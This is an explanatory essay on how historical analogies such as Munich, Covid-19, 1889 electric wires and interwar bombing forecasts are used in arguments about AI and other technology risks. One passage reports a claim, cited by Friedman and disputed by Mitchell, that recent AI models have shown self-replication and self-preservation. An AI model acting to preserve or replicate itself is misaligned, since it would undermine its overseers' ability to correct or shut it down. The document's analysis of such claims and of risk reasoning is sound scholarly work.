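# Historical Analogies in Arguments about Technology Risk: Appeasement, False Alarms and the Costs of Error

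## What does an argument from a past warning claim?

A historical analogy compares a past event with a present question, usually to argue for a course of action. Both sides use such analogies in disputes about whether a technology is dangerous. People who fear the technology point to dangers that governments let grow, such as Nazi Germany in the 1930s or Covid-19 in the first weeks of 2020, while people who think the fear is exaggerated point to old scares over railways, bicycles or electric light that look comic now. Historians, political scientists and psychologists have studied how these comparisons affect the people who make and hear them. Decision theorists have worked on the related problem of how much to spend against a harm that may never come. AI is the main current case, but people argued this way about war, public health, chemicals and energy long before it.

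The past event in an analogy is its source case. The present question to which someone applies it is the target case.

### Two arguments from 2026

The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman (2026) opens *It's time to cry wolf over AI* with President Donald Trump's remark on 10 February 2020 that by April, "when it gets a little warmer," Covid-19 "miraculously goes away." About a month later the United States went into lockdown. Friedman sees "a failure of imagination" in both the pandemic and the attacks of 11 September 2001, because experts had prepared for such events in theory but few pictured them actually happening. He thinks the same failure is happening with AI, and he would rather be remembered as the boy who cried wolf for nothing than as someone the wolf ate. He wants the United States and China to defend power grids, water systems and the internet together and to agree on limits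 for AI systems. He wants development to slow down until they have such an agreement.

Four months earlier the libertarian magazine Reason had released a video with the opposite lesson, *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*. Reason was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had announced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres until the country had strong safeguards. The video shows an 1889 cartoon that attacked electricity as an "unrestrained demon" after a lineman died in the wires over a New York street. The narrator says, "Thank god we didn't enact a moratorium."

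Friedman and Reason disagree about nearly everything, but they build their arguments the same way. Each takes a source case (official calm in February 2020; alarm over electric wires in 1889), claims that AI is like it, and draws a conclusion about what to do. The conclusion depends on the likeness, which is the part people most often leave unstated. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains about an argument that omits it, which says that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. He compares this to reasoning that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He then finds a similar problem in an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked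 out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this a good warning against ruling out superintelligent AI, but on reflection he could not easily say why it was better than the coffee argument.

The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025), an article from an Australian defence think-tank, argues that anyone who draws an analogy has decided that the past and present cases share the factors that determined the outcome, and that their differences do not matter. Friedman's likeness is between officials who did not picture the disaster in time, so his argument does not require AI to resemble a virus. Reason's argument depends on AI resembling electricity in being a technology with a dark side whose benefits were worth keeping. A critic has to challenge the likeness that the arguer relies on, so pointing out that software does not spread like a virus does not answer Friedman.

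### Harm, misjudgement and policy

Someone who argues from a past warning, or from a past failure to heed one, can be making up to three claims: that the harm is likely, that people are misjudging it, and that a given policy is right. A comparison can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

Friedman makes all three, and the Covid-19 comparison mainly supports the one about misjudgement. It shows that a president can be unconcerned a month before a catastrophe. It doesn't show whether AI systems will cause one, and for that Friedman relies chiefly on Eric Beinhocker of the University of Oxford, who says that the latest models have shown a capacity for "self-improvement, self-replication and self-preservation". People can contest that claim on technical grounds, as the cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell did with claims in Friedman's earlier columns. According to The Decoder's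 *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she argued that training data explained feats which Friedman had attributed to systems teaching themselves. If she is right, the comparison with February 2020 does not make his technical claims any stronger.

Friedman supports his policy with other historical examples. He cites Beinhocker's view that airlines and drug companies grew large because regulation made customers trust them, and he blames the harm done by social networks partly on a failure to hold their owners liable. The analogies in his column support different claims, so a reader could accept the one about pandemics while doubting the one about airlines.

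Reason divides the claims differently, accepting that AI carries risks but rejecting the policy. It calls mass surveillance and autonomous warfare "scary", and it sides with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to sign a Pentagon contract without a promise that the military would not use its technology for either. But it argues that a moratorium would give rival countries an advantage, that regulation is too slow for the technology, and that developers should build respect for liberty into the models themselves. The cartoon supports at most the objection to a moratorium, because even if stopping electricity would have been a blunder, regulating it might not have been.

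The separation also explains how people can use the same past case to support opposite conclusions. About a week before Friedman's column, The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), on a conservative American website, invoked the pandemic to call for "a pause on the AI panic". Roger Bate argues from the pandemic at greater length in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*. He had previously believed that fears about AI would prove exaggerated and fade, as fears about railways, bicycles and electricity had. Covid-19 shook his confidence in institutions. He writes that authorities with incomplete data chose extreme measures, pushed aside rival hypotheses and seldom admitted error, and he expects them to handle AI no better.

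Friedman means the weeks in which officials did little about Covid, and Bate means the months and years in which they did a great deal. The two hardly contradict each other about the past, since a government can do too little at first and too much later. "Covid" is therefore too broad to serve as a source case unless the writer specifies which decision is meant, who made it and on what date.

### What happened in New York in 1889

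The event behind Reason's source case does not fit the use made of it very well. The source is a cartoon, *An Unrestrained Demon*, from the cover of the satirical magazine *Judge* for 26 October 1889. It shows electricity as a spider with a web of wires for trapping people. Reason quotes a description of a corpse smouldering in the tangle for most of an hour, which comes from a library's catalogue note on the cartoon and refers to a real death. On 11 October John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, was working above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan on what he took to be low-voltage telegraph lines. He grabbed one that had come into contact with a high-voltage line many blocks away, and the current killed him almost at once.

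He was not the only victim. A coroner's report on one death that year called the overhead wires "a constant danger to life", according to NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*. Mayor Hugh Grant said he would rather see every electric light in the city stop than be responsible for another death. He then ordered the current turned off for the arc lights, the powerful lamps that lit the main streets. More than a thousand lights went dark on 14 October, according to the historian Jill Jonnes (2004) in *New York City's First Blackout*. The companies sought injunctions and for a while got them. *Electric Lighting*, a February 1890 newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, relays cables from New York reporting that city workers were chopping down miles of wire, the Brush company was dismissing about 500 men and the streets were about to go back to gas lighting.

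So New York did have a moratorium, though it was local and partial and did not end the use of electricity. Over the next few years, according to the City University of New York, the remaining poles came down and the wires went underground. *Fearing electricity* (Sullivan, 1995) describes Americans of the period as wanting electric light while fearing its physical hazards. Both attitudes seem sensible for people who walked under those wires. An advocate of pausing AI could tell this story with as much right as Reason. Reason could fairly reply that switching off badly insulated street lamps in one city is a much smaller step than halting data centre construction nationwide. Either way, the dispute is now about how alike the two cases are, as it should be, rather than about the cartoon.

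That's Nonsense's *Does image show anti-electricity cartoon from 1889/1890?* records that people had already shared the same drawing online to mock fears of 5G mobile networks. Modern viewers find it funny partly because the wires are gone. Alexander similarly notes that kings feared coffee houses would foster revolution, and that people did organise revolutions in them.

### Errors of reaction and errors of warning

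In everyday speech, people confuse mistakes in what they did with mistakes in what they were told to expect. Underreaction means doing less about a danger than the evidence available at the time warranted, and overreaction means doing more. Both terms describe conduct relative to what people could have known. The terms "false alarm" and "missed danger" describe outcomes. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted, and a missed danger is a real harm that people did not act on in time.

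A government can miss a danger without underreacting if it had no sign of the threat. It can also respond to a false alarm without overreacting, if it takes a moderate precaution on good evidence and the threat turns out not to be real. The condition "even if nobody had acted" in the definition of a false alarm matters for cases like New York's. The warnings about overhead wires there were true, even though deaths from the wires could hardly continue once they were underground.

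Some scholars define the terms by results instead. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* calls a policy an overreaction if it imposes real or perceived social costs without offsetting benefits. By that definition, evacuating ahead of a hurricane that turns away at the last minute could count as an overreaction, even if the forecast was good. The definition is reasonable for counting social costs but not for judging the people who ordered the evacuation. In *Theorising Over- and Under-Reaction in International Public Policy*, the political scientist Christoph Meyer observes that the two errors can do equal harm, but that studies of intelligence and foreign policy tend to look only at underreaction. Anyone who takes source cases from that literature will therefore find more underreactions than overreactions.

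Sceptics make deflationary arguments, meaning arguments that a risk is smaller than people fear. These may rest on history ("they said that about electricity") or on how the supposed harm would occur, as Mitchell's objection to Friedman does. They usually lower the estimate of a risk but seldom bring it to zero.

### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

Underreaction and overreaction should be judged by the evidence of the time, even though the outcome is much easier to see, because a sound choice under uncertainty will sometimes end badly. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) gives a standard example. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that stops him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead with it, and the man dies.

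The decision was reasonable. Even if the better life expectancy applies only to patients who survive surgery, the operation offers a 92% chance of about 15 more years, or 13.8 years on average, compared with 10 years without it. It also offers relief from pain. The patient's death doesn't change that calculation. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who calls a decision "a bet" that should be judged by the stakes and the odds.

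People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students a set of medical cases, some of them identical except for the ending, and asked them to rate the quality of thinking behind each decision on a scale from −3 to 3. A physician's decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time, the failed version higher 9% of the time, and the two alike in the rest. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports the same effect in a replication with 692 people recruited online.

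Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be evidence about decisions. When an observer does not know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect that there were warning signs. Outcomes can also teach people the odds for the next decision of the same kind. But the students had all the information that the physician had, so they could learn nothing more about his thinking from the outcome. Historians of a well-documented crisis are often close to the students' position. Once they have read the memoranda, the catastrophe that followed should add little to their verdict. Similarly, the lockdown of March 2020 cannot show by itself that Trump's remark in February was an underreaction, because that depends on what information his government had when he made it.

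### The Munich agreement

The most familiar source case for underreaction is Munich. In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, and threatened war. At a conference in Munich at the end of that month, Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany could have it. Czechoslovakia was excluded from the talks. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, returned home promising "peace for our time". In March 1939 German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands. In September Germany invaded Poland, and Britain and France went to war.

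People who use the Munich analogy argue that yielding now would repeat the error Britain and France made at Munich in 1938. In 2025, for example, critics used it against Trump's proposal that Ukraine give up territory for peace with Russia, and The Strategist replied that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. People who draw the analogy usually make all three claims together: the aggressor will want more, the people in charge are deceiving themselves about him, and the remedy is to stand firm. The events of 1939 show that Munich was a missed danger. Whether Chamberlain underreacted is a separate question, which depends on what he and his ministers knew in September 1938 and what else they could have done.

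## What went wrong in 1938, and was technology part of it?

The usual verdict is that Chamberlain underreacted. On this view, each concession encouraged Hitler to demand more, and firmness would have stopped him or at least led to his defeat sooner. Historians have debated this since the 1960s without agreeing. They have also studied how much the British feared a new technology, a factor the popular version leaves out. Before the war, officials in London estimated that German bombers might kill hundreds of thousands of civilians in the first two months.

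### Where the verdict came from

In the summer of 1940, with Britain facing invasion, three journalists writing as "Cato" produced *Guilty Men* in a few days. They condemned Chamberlain for trusting Hitler and for failing to rearm adequately. The historian Peden notes in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* that the attack came from the left. One of the three, Michael Foot, later led the Labour Party, which had long complained that the government let Japan take Manchuria and Italy take Ethiopia.

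Winston Churchill made the lasting case against appeasement in 1948, in the first volume of his history of the war. He claimed that Britain, France and the Soviet Union could "easily" have stopped Hitler in 1938, and that Chamberlain's delay meant fighting in the worst possible circumstances, without a Soviet alliance and against a Germany that had absorbed Czechoslovakia's resources.

Those claims need different evidence. Whether a firm stand would have prevented war depends on how Hitler would have responded to a threat, or on whether his generals would have overthrown him. Churchill's admirers have supposed that the generals would have done so, but the historian Donald Watt doubted it, and nobody can now find out. Whether 1938 was a better year to fight than 1939 depends largely on how armies, air forces and weapons stocks compared, and historians have good records of those.

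Churchill's conduct in the 1930s was less consistent than his book suggests. Peden recounts that Churchill accepted Hitler's 1936 occupation of the Rhineland, a border zone that the peace settlement had demilitarised. As late as December 1937 he was willing to consider giving Germany colonies.

### The case for Chamberlain

A. J. P. Taylor disputed Churchill's account in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961). Taylor held that informed British opinion had come to see the Treaty of Versailles as illegitimate, because it denied self-determination to German minorities in eastern Europe, and that Chamberlain acted at Munich out of concern for their rights. He said almost every British newspaper had praised the result. An earlier biographer, Keith Feiling, had argued from Chamberlain's diary and letters to his sisters that Chamberlain thought it impossible to ask the British public to die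 to keep German speakers inside Czechoslovakia.

A 1967 law opened government archives 20 years earlier than before, and historians could then see from the Cabinet's papers how far money and military weakness had limited ministers' choices. Britain had potential enemies in Germany, Italy and Japan at once. Chamberlain saw defence as a balance between producing arms and preserving the economy that would have to pay for a war. The forces were also unready. Crossland, in *Britain's Air Defences and the Munich Crisis*, quotes a September 1938 report in which the Air Ministry admitted that the air force was in the middle of expanding and that its preparedness for war was "not at a high level".

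Historians who stress these limits are known as revisionists. The political scientists Ripsman and Levy took their case further in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008), arguing that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. Ripsman and Levy say these leaders believed that the balance of power had moved in Germany's favour by 1936 and that rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade, so they made concessions to delay the confrontation until then. In Christopher Layne's variant, Chamberlain wanted time to build an air force strong enough to deter Germany, so that Britain would not have to fight at all.

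If either account is right, Munich was not the self-deception that most people have in mind when they mention it. The Royal Air Force won the Battle of Britain in 1940 with aircraft that Chamberlain's government had ordered, which gives this view some support.

### What the extra year bought

Germany used the time better than Britain did, which weakens the buying-time defence. Pischedda (2022), in *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect*, accepts that British leaders were trying to buy time and examines what they gained. On an index that combines military, industrial and demographic strength, Germany's share of the great powers' total capabilities rose from 14% in 1934 to 24% in 1939, while Britain's rose from 9.5% to 13%. The combined share of Britain and France fell slightly over the same period, from 19% to 18.5%.

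The pattern was the same in the year after Munich, when Germany's forces grew faster than the Allies'. French divisions on the western front outnumbered German ones by five to one at the time of Munich, but by only two and a half to one when war broke out. Germany went from three armoured divisions to six, while the Allies had no comparable units. Between October 1938 and September 1939 the number of German military aircraft rose by 179% and the number of British ones by 91%. German air strength grew faster even if the comparison is limited to the air defence of Britain, with German bombers and fighters set against British fighters.

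Germany had also gained Czechoslovakia's weapons, arms factories and raw materials without a fight. To take them by force in 1938, its army would have had to attack through mountains and fortifications while its own western defences were still at an early stage. The military historian Williamson Murray concluded that a war that autumn would have been hard but would have ended in the collapse of the Nazi regime, with considerably smaller losses than in the war that came. This is a counterfactual, and it depends on France holding out. The number of aircraft is also a poor guide to their quality. The historian John Charmley argued that if ministers had expanded the air force as fast as Churchill wanted, Britain would have had more obsolescent aircraft that were of no use in the summer of 1940.

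Pischedda attributes the gap between the plan and the result to competition neglect, the tendency to concentrate on one's own abilities and give too little attention to those of rivals. Psychologists have documented it in entrepreneurs and in participants in market games. A government that wants to delay a war should ask whether it will be stronger relative to its enemy later. Pischedda studied British policymakers' decisions in 1937 and 1938 and argues that they asked instead whether Britain would be stronger than it was at the time. He finds little evidence that they tried to estimate Britain's future relative strength and got it wrong.

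### Whether there were alternatives

In 1993 R. A. C. Parker took a position between Churchill's and the revisionists'. According to Peden, Parker accepted that economic and strategic circumstances restricted Chamberlain's options, and he rejected the charge in *Guilty Men* that Chamberlain had recklessly neglected rearmament. But he found that whenever Chamberlain had a choice between conciliation and resistance, he chose conciliation. Parker thought Britain should have formed a close alliance with France and gathered other states around it, including the Soviet Union. In his view, Chamberlain removed any chance of an effective deterrent by persisting with appeasement, worrying about what rearmament would do to the economy and opposing a Soviet alliance.

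Tim Bouverie makes a similar objection in History Hit's *Did Appeasement Allow the British Breathing Space to Rearm?* (2019). When colleagues urged Chamberlain after Munich to speed up rearmament, he refused, arguing that he had brought back peace. A leader who was only playing for time should have welcomed the suggestion. The refusal is evidence against the claim that Chamberlain himself was buying time, though others in the government may have been.

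The limits on Chamberlain were also partly political. *When states appease* (2014) describes a prime minister who had strong partisan and electoral reasons to spend at home, and for whom appeasement was a way to reconcile the demand for security with his party's domestic goals. A shortage of money is a weaker excuse if it resulted from his party's priorities than if any government would have faced it.

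An alliance with the Soviet Union remains the least certain alternative. Michael Jabara Carley, who worked in the Moscow archives, is sure that Britain and France could have formed one in the summer of 1939 if not for Chamberlain's anti-Communism. Parker still thought in 2000 that the evidence of Stalin's intentions was inadequate. Andrew Stedman examined several alternatives, including alliances, faster rearmament and action through the League of Nations, and concluded that none would have deterred Hitler.

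Stedman's conclusion is compatible with Murray's, because a state may fail to deter a war and still win it with fewer losses by fighting earlier. The evidence for Churchill's claim about timing is therefore fairly strong, but his claim that war was easily preventable remains a guess. Chamberlain probably did underreact, more because he misjudged how delay would affect the threat than because he failed to see it.

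### Fifty casualties a ton

British planners made a different sort of mistake about bombing. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), traces their forecasts to 18 German aeroplane raids on London in 1917 and 1918. The two daytime raids had caused about 121 casualties per ton of bombs, and the 16 night raids had caused 52. In 1924 the Air Staff, the air force's senior planners, settled on an estimate of 50 casualties per ton for densely populated areas, a third of them deaths.

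Officials then multiplied that figure by the tonnage they expected, which kept rising. In 1924 they thought an enemy might drop 100 tons on London in the first 24 hours. In 1934 the estimate was 150 tons a day. By 1937 it was 644 tons a day, with a possible 3,500 tons on the first day, a number that included some allowance for a supposed German love of the colossal.

That same year, the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British planning for war, was considering compensation for civilians. According to *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss's next chapter, the committee assumed that an attack would last sixty days and leave perhaps 600,000 people dead and 1.2 million injured. At fifty casualties per ton of bombs, those figures imply 600 tons a day. The Home Office considered mass burials and burning bodies in lime, because coffins would have taken 20 million square feet of timber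 a month.

The multiplier was much less solid than the plans that officials built on it. Titmuss lists its faults:

- The Air Staff divided 1,088 casualties by 21 tons of bombs. The official history of the air war later put the tonnage at about 24.5, which lowers the ratio to about 45.
- Two raids accounted for more than 40% of the casualties, and a single hit on a printing works killed 38 people.
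- The total included 130 people hit by Britain's own anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush to a shelter. Removing them as well brings the ratio down to about 38.
- A fixed ratio ignored the fact that a city under heavy attack empties, so that later bombs find fewer people.

Britain as a whole suffered only 16 casualties per ton of bombs in the First World War. The Air Staff had reason to use a higher figure for London, which was far more crowded, but their sample was tiny. *Air Raid Casualties in the First World War* (2015) counts 1,413 deaths from raids on Britain in that war. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of fifty casualties per ton had come from, but they kept applying it to each new estimate of tonnage.

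Evidence from Spain at first seemed to confirm the fear. After raids on Barcelona in March 1938, reports put casualties at 3,000 from 42 tons of bombs, and at the end of the year the Home Office adopted a ratio of 72 casualties a ton. *Repost*, on the air-power history blog Airminded, lists the assumptions planners held by then: 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day, 700 tons a day afterwards and 24 deaths a ton. Over sixty days, these imply more than a million deaths. About six months after adopting the higher ratio, the Home Office received figures for nearly the whole war in Barcelona, which came to 17 casualties a ton.

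Planners also expected panic. Between December 1937 and the Munich crisis, the head of London's police talked to the army about a request for 17,000 regular troops to control crowds fleeing the capital. In October 1938 a group of eminent psychiatrists suggested to the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, that meant three to four million cases in six months. Titmuss searched thousands of official papers and found hardly any basis for this fear beyond "instinctive opinion".

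### What the bombers did

The German air force killed many people in Britain, but far fewer than planners had feared. The figures below come from Titmuss's later chapter *Arithmetic of Stress*.

| | Pre-war estimate | Wartime experience |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | About 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities, 1940–41 |
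| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Houses lost beyond repair | At least 500,000 in twelve months | 222,000 in the whole war |

The fear of bombing was therefore exaggerated, but it was not a false alarm, because bombing did real harm. Precautions may also explain part of the gap between predicted and actual casualties. People were living in shelters, many had left the cities, and the Germans did not begin mass attacks on London until a year after war broke out. Titmuss thought the difference in casualties per ton was far too wide to have only technical or statistical causes. He also blamed uncritical use of the 1917–18 figures, exaggerated ideas of German strength and a lack of research into high explosive, which the government had been unwilling to fund.

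Planners also underestimated how many people would lose their homes. Each ton of bombs damaged more houses than they had expected, and for every civilian killed, 35 people were bombed out of their homes. Bombing left about 2.25 million people homeless at some point before the end of June 1941. The authorities had prepared for mass death and panic, and the scale of homelessness surprised them.

Titmuss did not think the planners foolish, because they had a duty to consider the worst and could not know when an attack would come or how heavy it would be. Those were good reasons to prepare hospital beds for a disaster, but weaker reasons to assume that war would probably bring one. Titmuss himself observes that statements of possibility sometimes came to be accepted as fact.

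### How the fear affected policy

Fear of the bomber was widespread well before Munich. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". In 1934 the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, said that the German air menace, though not imminent, was "closer to our hearts" because Germany was so near (Airminded, 2005, citing Uri Bialer's *The Shadow of the Bomber*). During the crisis of September 1938 the press covered air-raid preparations vividly, and many people supported giving up the Sudetenland because they believed that war would destroy civilisation.

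Historians disagree about how much the fear influenced Chamberlain. Taylor denied that it was Chamberlain's motive. Churchill, who opposed the policy, wrote after the war that ministers had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London" if they quarrelled with Hitler. The fear could have mattered without being decisive. Someone who expects 600,000 deaths from a war will accept a worse settlement to avoid it than someone who expects 60,000, even if they agree about Hitler.

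The forecast was especially misleading for 1938. Pischedda gives two reasons why Germany was unlikely to bomb Britain heavily that autumn. German doctrine put support for the army first, and the army would have been busy in Czechoslovakia and on the French border. German fighters also lacked the range to escort bombers from Germany to Britain, and unescorted bombers were extremely vulnerable. Even in 1940, flying from captured bases on the French coast, the fighters could barely reach London.

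Churchill shared the exaggerated fear of bombing, but he used it to argue for rearmament rather than concessions. In 1934 he told Parliament that continuous air attack would drive three or four million people out of London. Chamberlain's government also spent heavily on air power, and Layne believes that Chamberlain hoped the threat of British bombing would deter Germany. The fear of bombing may have contributed to both the Munich agreement and the production of the aircraft that defended Britain two years later.

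At Munich, therefore, leaders overestimated one danger and underestimated another. Zara Steiner describes the underestimate as a "fatally flawed" reading of Hitler's character, while Pischedda describes it as inattention to how fast Germany was arming. On either account, the history gives some support to both sides of an argument about a new technology. Someone who warns of the technology can cite 1938 as a case of leaders letting a danger grow, and a sceptic can cite it as a case of inflated fears of a technology distorting policy.

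### When concessions work

Before Munich, "appeasement" was a respectable word for settling grievances peacefully. In 1927 the Foreign Office used it for the Locarno Treaty, in which Britain and Italy guaranteed Germany's western frontiers. Churchill praised a 1936 speech in which Anthony Eden called for "the appeasement of Europe". In *Review Essay*, DiMuccio (1998) complains that most journalists and politicians, and many scholars, have ignored the serious research on appeasement and relied on the image left by its failure in the 1930s.

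The research does not support a rule that concessions always fail. Ripsman and Levy define appeasement as a strategy of sustained, unequal concessions intended to avoid war, at least for a while. They distinguish three purposes for the strategy, and each requires something different for it to work.

A government may appease an adversary to settle its grievances for good, which can succeed only if the adversary wants something limited and will stop when it has it. Hitler did not stop after the Sudetenland. A government may also conciliate a lesser rival to concentrate on a greater one, which makes sense when it lacks the strength to fight both and the concessions do not make the lesser rival a serious threat. In the 1930s both Churchill and Chamberlain favoured friendship with Fascist Italy, and as late as 1937 they had not split over Germany. Finally, a government may appease an adversary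 to buy time, which works only if it gains more from the delay than the adversary does.

Chamberlain's policy failed to settle grievances, and on Pischedda's figures it also failed as a way of buying time. This is good evidence that concessions to an expansionist power that is arming faster are dangerous, but poor evidence about concessions to a state with narrower aims or one that is growing weaker.

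### The features of the 1938 case

Four features distinguished the Munich crisis, and anyone who compares another danger to it should say which of them that danger shares.

The danger in 1938 came from Hitler, who wanted territory, watched what other governments did and adjusted his plans accordingly. Firmness was a possible remedy because concessions could encourage him and threats could, in principle, deter him.

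Hitler's demands grew after each concession. He remilitarized the Rhineland and, in March 1938, annexed Austria before he took the Sudetenland. He then moved on to the rest of the Czech lands and Poland. The sequence alone does not prove that concessions caused the later demands, because he may have intended to make them anyway. John Ruggiero argues that Chamberlain's deference convinced Hitler that Britain and France would not fight for Poland. Peter Neville replies that Chamberlain made it plain that an invasion would mean war.

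The balance of power was shifting towards Germany, partly because of the concessions. Handing over the Sudetenland symbolised British weakness, but it also deprived Czechoslovakia of its defences and allowed Germany to take the country's arms and industry without a battle.

Finally, if Murray is right, waiting hurt Britain and France, because they had a better chance of defeating Germany in the autumn of 1938 than a year later. According to Ripsman and Levy, British leaders believed the opposite, that their position would improve if they waited. People who held these two views could have agreed about Hitler's intentions and still disagreed about whether to fight in 1938.

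## Why do scholars distrust the analogies that leaders use?

Leaders were citing Munich as a lesson within a few years of the Second World War. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) quotes President Harry Truman, who told Congress in July 1950, weeks after North Korea attacked South Korea, that free nations had learned "the fateful lesson of the 1930's". Since the 1970s historians and political scientists have mostly criticized how leaders argue from the past. They mainly complain that leaders pick comparisons carelessly and rarely check them. Some scholars, however, doubt that the comparisons influence decisions at all.

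### Eden and the Suez Canal

In July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company, in which the British government held a large stake. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, had been foreign secretary until February 1938, when he resigned after disagreeing with Chamberlain over talks with Italy. He was an exception to The Strategist's observation that few people who cite Munich have first-hand experience of it.

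Eden wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower to win American support for using force. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, quotes the letter, in which Eden recalls Hitler's "series of carefully planned movements" and calls the seizure of the canal "the opening gambit" in a campaign to expel Western influence from Arab countries. Eden expected Eisenhower to argue for waiting until Nasser had shown his intentions, and replied in advance that this argument had prevailed in 1936, the year Hitler remilitarised the Rhineland.

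Eden's answer would justify attacking almost any leader who seized an asset. Most such leaders do not go on to conquer a continent, and other governments usually have to wait for more evidence to tell which ones will. Eden needed grounds other than his memory of 1936 for thinking that Nasser wanted much more than the canal. By September 1938 Hitler had already moved into the Rhineland and Austria, whereas Eden was predicting a whole series of moves from what he took to be the first. Unlike Germany then, Egypt was not overtaking Britain militarily, so Britain had less to lose by waiting.

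Eisenhower refused to support Eden. Britain and France attacked Egypt alongside Israel that autumn but withdrew under American pressure, and Eden resigned in January 1957. Mumford thinks Eden used the memory of a "good" war against Hitler to improve the image of a "bad" one against Nasser. Eden may also have believed the comparison, and we can't tell from his letter which motive was stronger because he wrote it to persuade.

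### Why the same cases come to mind

According to Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, the historian Ernest May found in 1973 that policymakers rely on the first comparison that occurs to them and do not test whether it applies to the present.

In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis tried to explain which comparisons would occur to a leader first. According to Mumford's summary, politicians tend to draw on events they experienced themselves and on events that marked their generation when it first became aware of politics, as Vietnam did for many Americans in the 1970s. Governments and armies also tend to look back to the last war they fought. Mumford adds events so notorious that every generation learns about them, such as Munich. An event can be easy to remember for any of these reasons without being similar to the present problem.

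Jervis's second complaint was that people draw "superficial and overgeneralized" lessons from the cases they recall, because they credit or blame the policy that came before an outcome without looking closely at what caused it. The popular lesson of Munich, for example, treats the concessions as the cause of the war because they came first.

May's and Jervis's explanations imply different remedies. If leaders' only mistake is to stop searching too early, an adviser can help by suggesting more cases. If they also misread the cases they have, they will draw superficial lessons from the new ones too, and somebody will have to study why each event turned out as it did.

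### Three analogies for Vietnam

*Analogies at War* (Khong 1992), the fullest study of how analogies affect a decision, used interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents to find out how historical comparisons influenced American escalation in Vietnam. In early 1965 South Vietnam, an American ally, was losing a war against communist insurgents supported by North Vietnam. Over the next few months President Lyndon Johnson began sustained bombing of the North and committed large ground forces in the South.

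In *Analogies at War* Khong describes six tasks for which decision-makers use an analogy:

- defining what kind of situation they face
- estimating what is at stake
- suggesting a response
- predicting how likely each option is to succeed
- judging whether each option is morally right
- identifying the dangers of each option

This means that a historian who finds an official mentioning Munich can also ask which options the comparison favoured and whether the official then chose one of them.

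In Khong's account, the comparison with Korea mattered most. Johnson's officials saw in Vietnam another communist North attacking a non-communist South. The United States had sent troops to Korea and South Korea had survived, which suggested that intervention could work again. But Korea also gave them a reason for restraint. When American and allied forces advanced towards the Chinese border in late 1950, China entered the war and drove them back. To avoid a repeat, the officials decided against invading North Vietnam and increased the bombing gradually, so that they could watch for a Chinese reaction.

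The Munich analogy was more useful for describing the stakes. At a meeting in July 1965, Henry Cabot Lodge, soon to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared reluctance to send troops with Western indolence at Munich. The comparison implied that retreat would lead to a larger war. But someone who accepted it could have supported either a small deployment or an all-out attack on the North, because both would have counted as standing firm. Khong therefore needs the Korean analogy to explain why Johnson's government chose gradual escalation over harsher measures.

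The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu was an argument for staying out of Vietnam. In 1954 Vietnamese forces besieged and captured the garrison there, and France gave up its war in Indochina. George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, warned Johnson that the United States could fail as France had. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied in a June 1965 memorandum that the United States was in a different position, because France had been a colonial power with weak governments at home, fighting an unpopular war.

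Bundy was right about the differences, but they only partly answered Ball's argument. France had lost in part because its enemy was skilful, willing to accept heavy losses and hard to find in that terrain. American troops would face the same enemy in the same country, whether or not their government wanted a colony. Dien Bien Phu was also closer to the American war than Korea or Munich was, because it was fought in Vietnam against many of the same commanders.

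Khong's evidence is strongest on the form of the intervention. The documents show that officials referred to 1950 when they worried about China. But that worry was hardly a mistake in reasoning by analogy, because China's conduct in Korea was direct evidence of what the same government might do on another of its borders. Korea was a much weaker basis for predicting that intervention would succeed. People on both sides of the debate used analogies with the Korean War, according to NYSEAN's *Americanizing The Vietnam War*, a teaching case on the decisions of 1964 and 1965.

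### Listing likenesses and differences

May later worked with the political scientist Richard Neustadt on a remedy. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) responded to what War on the Rocks, an American website on defence, describes as haphazard uses of history that had contributed to foreign and domestic policy failures. Neustadt and May thought that officials in a new situation rushed to decide what to do before establishing what was happening. They proposed a simple written routine. Officials first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are assuming. When somebody suggests a past case, they list how it resembles and differs from the present before drawing any lesson from it.

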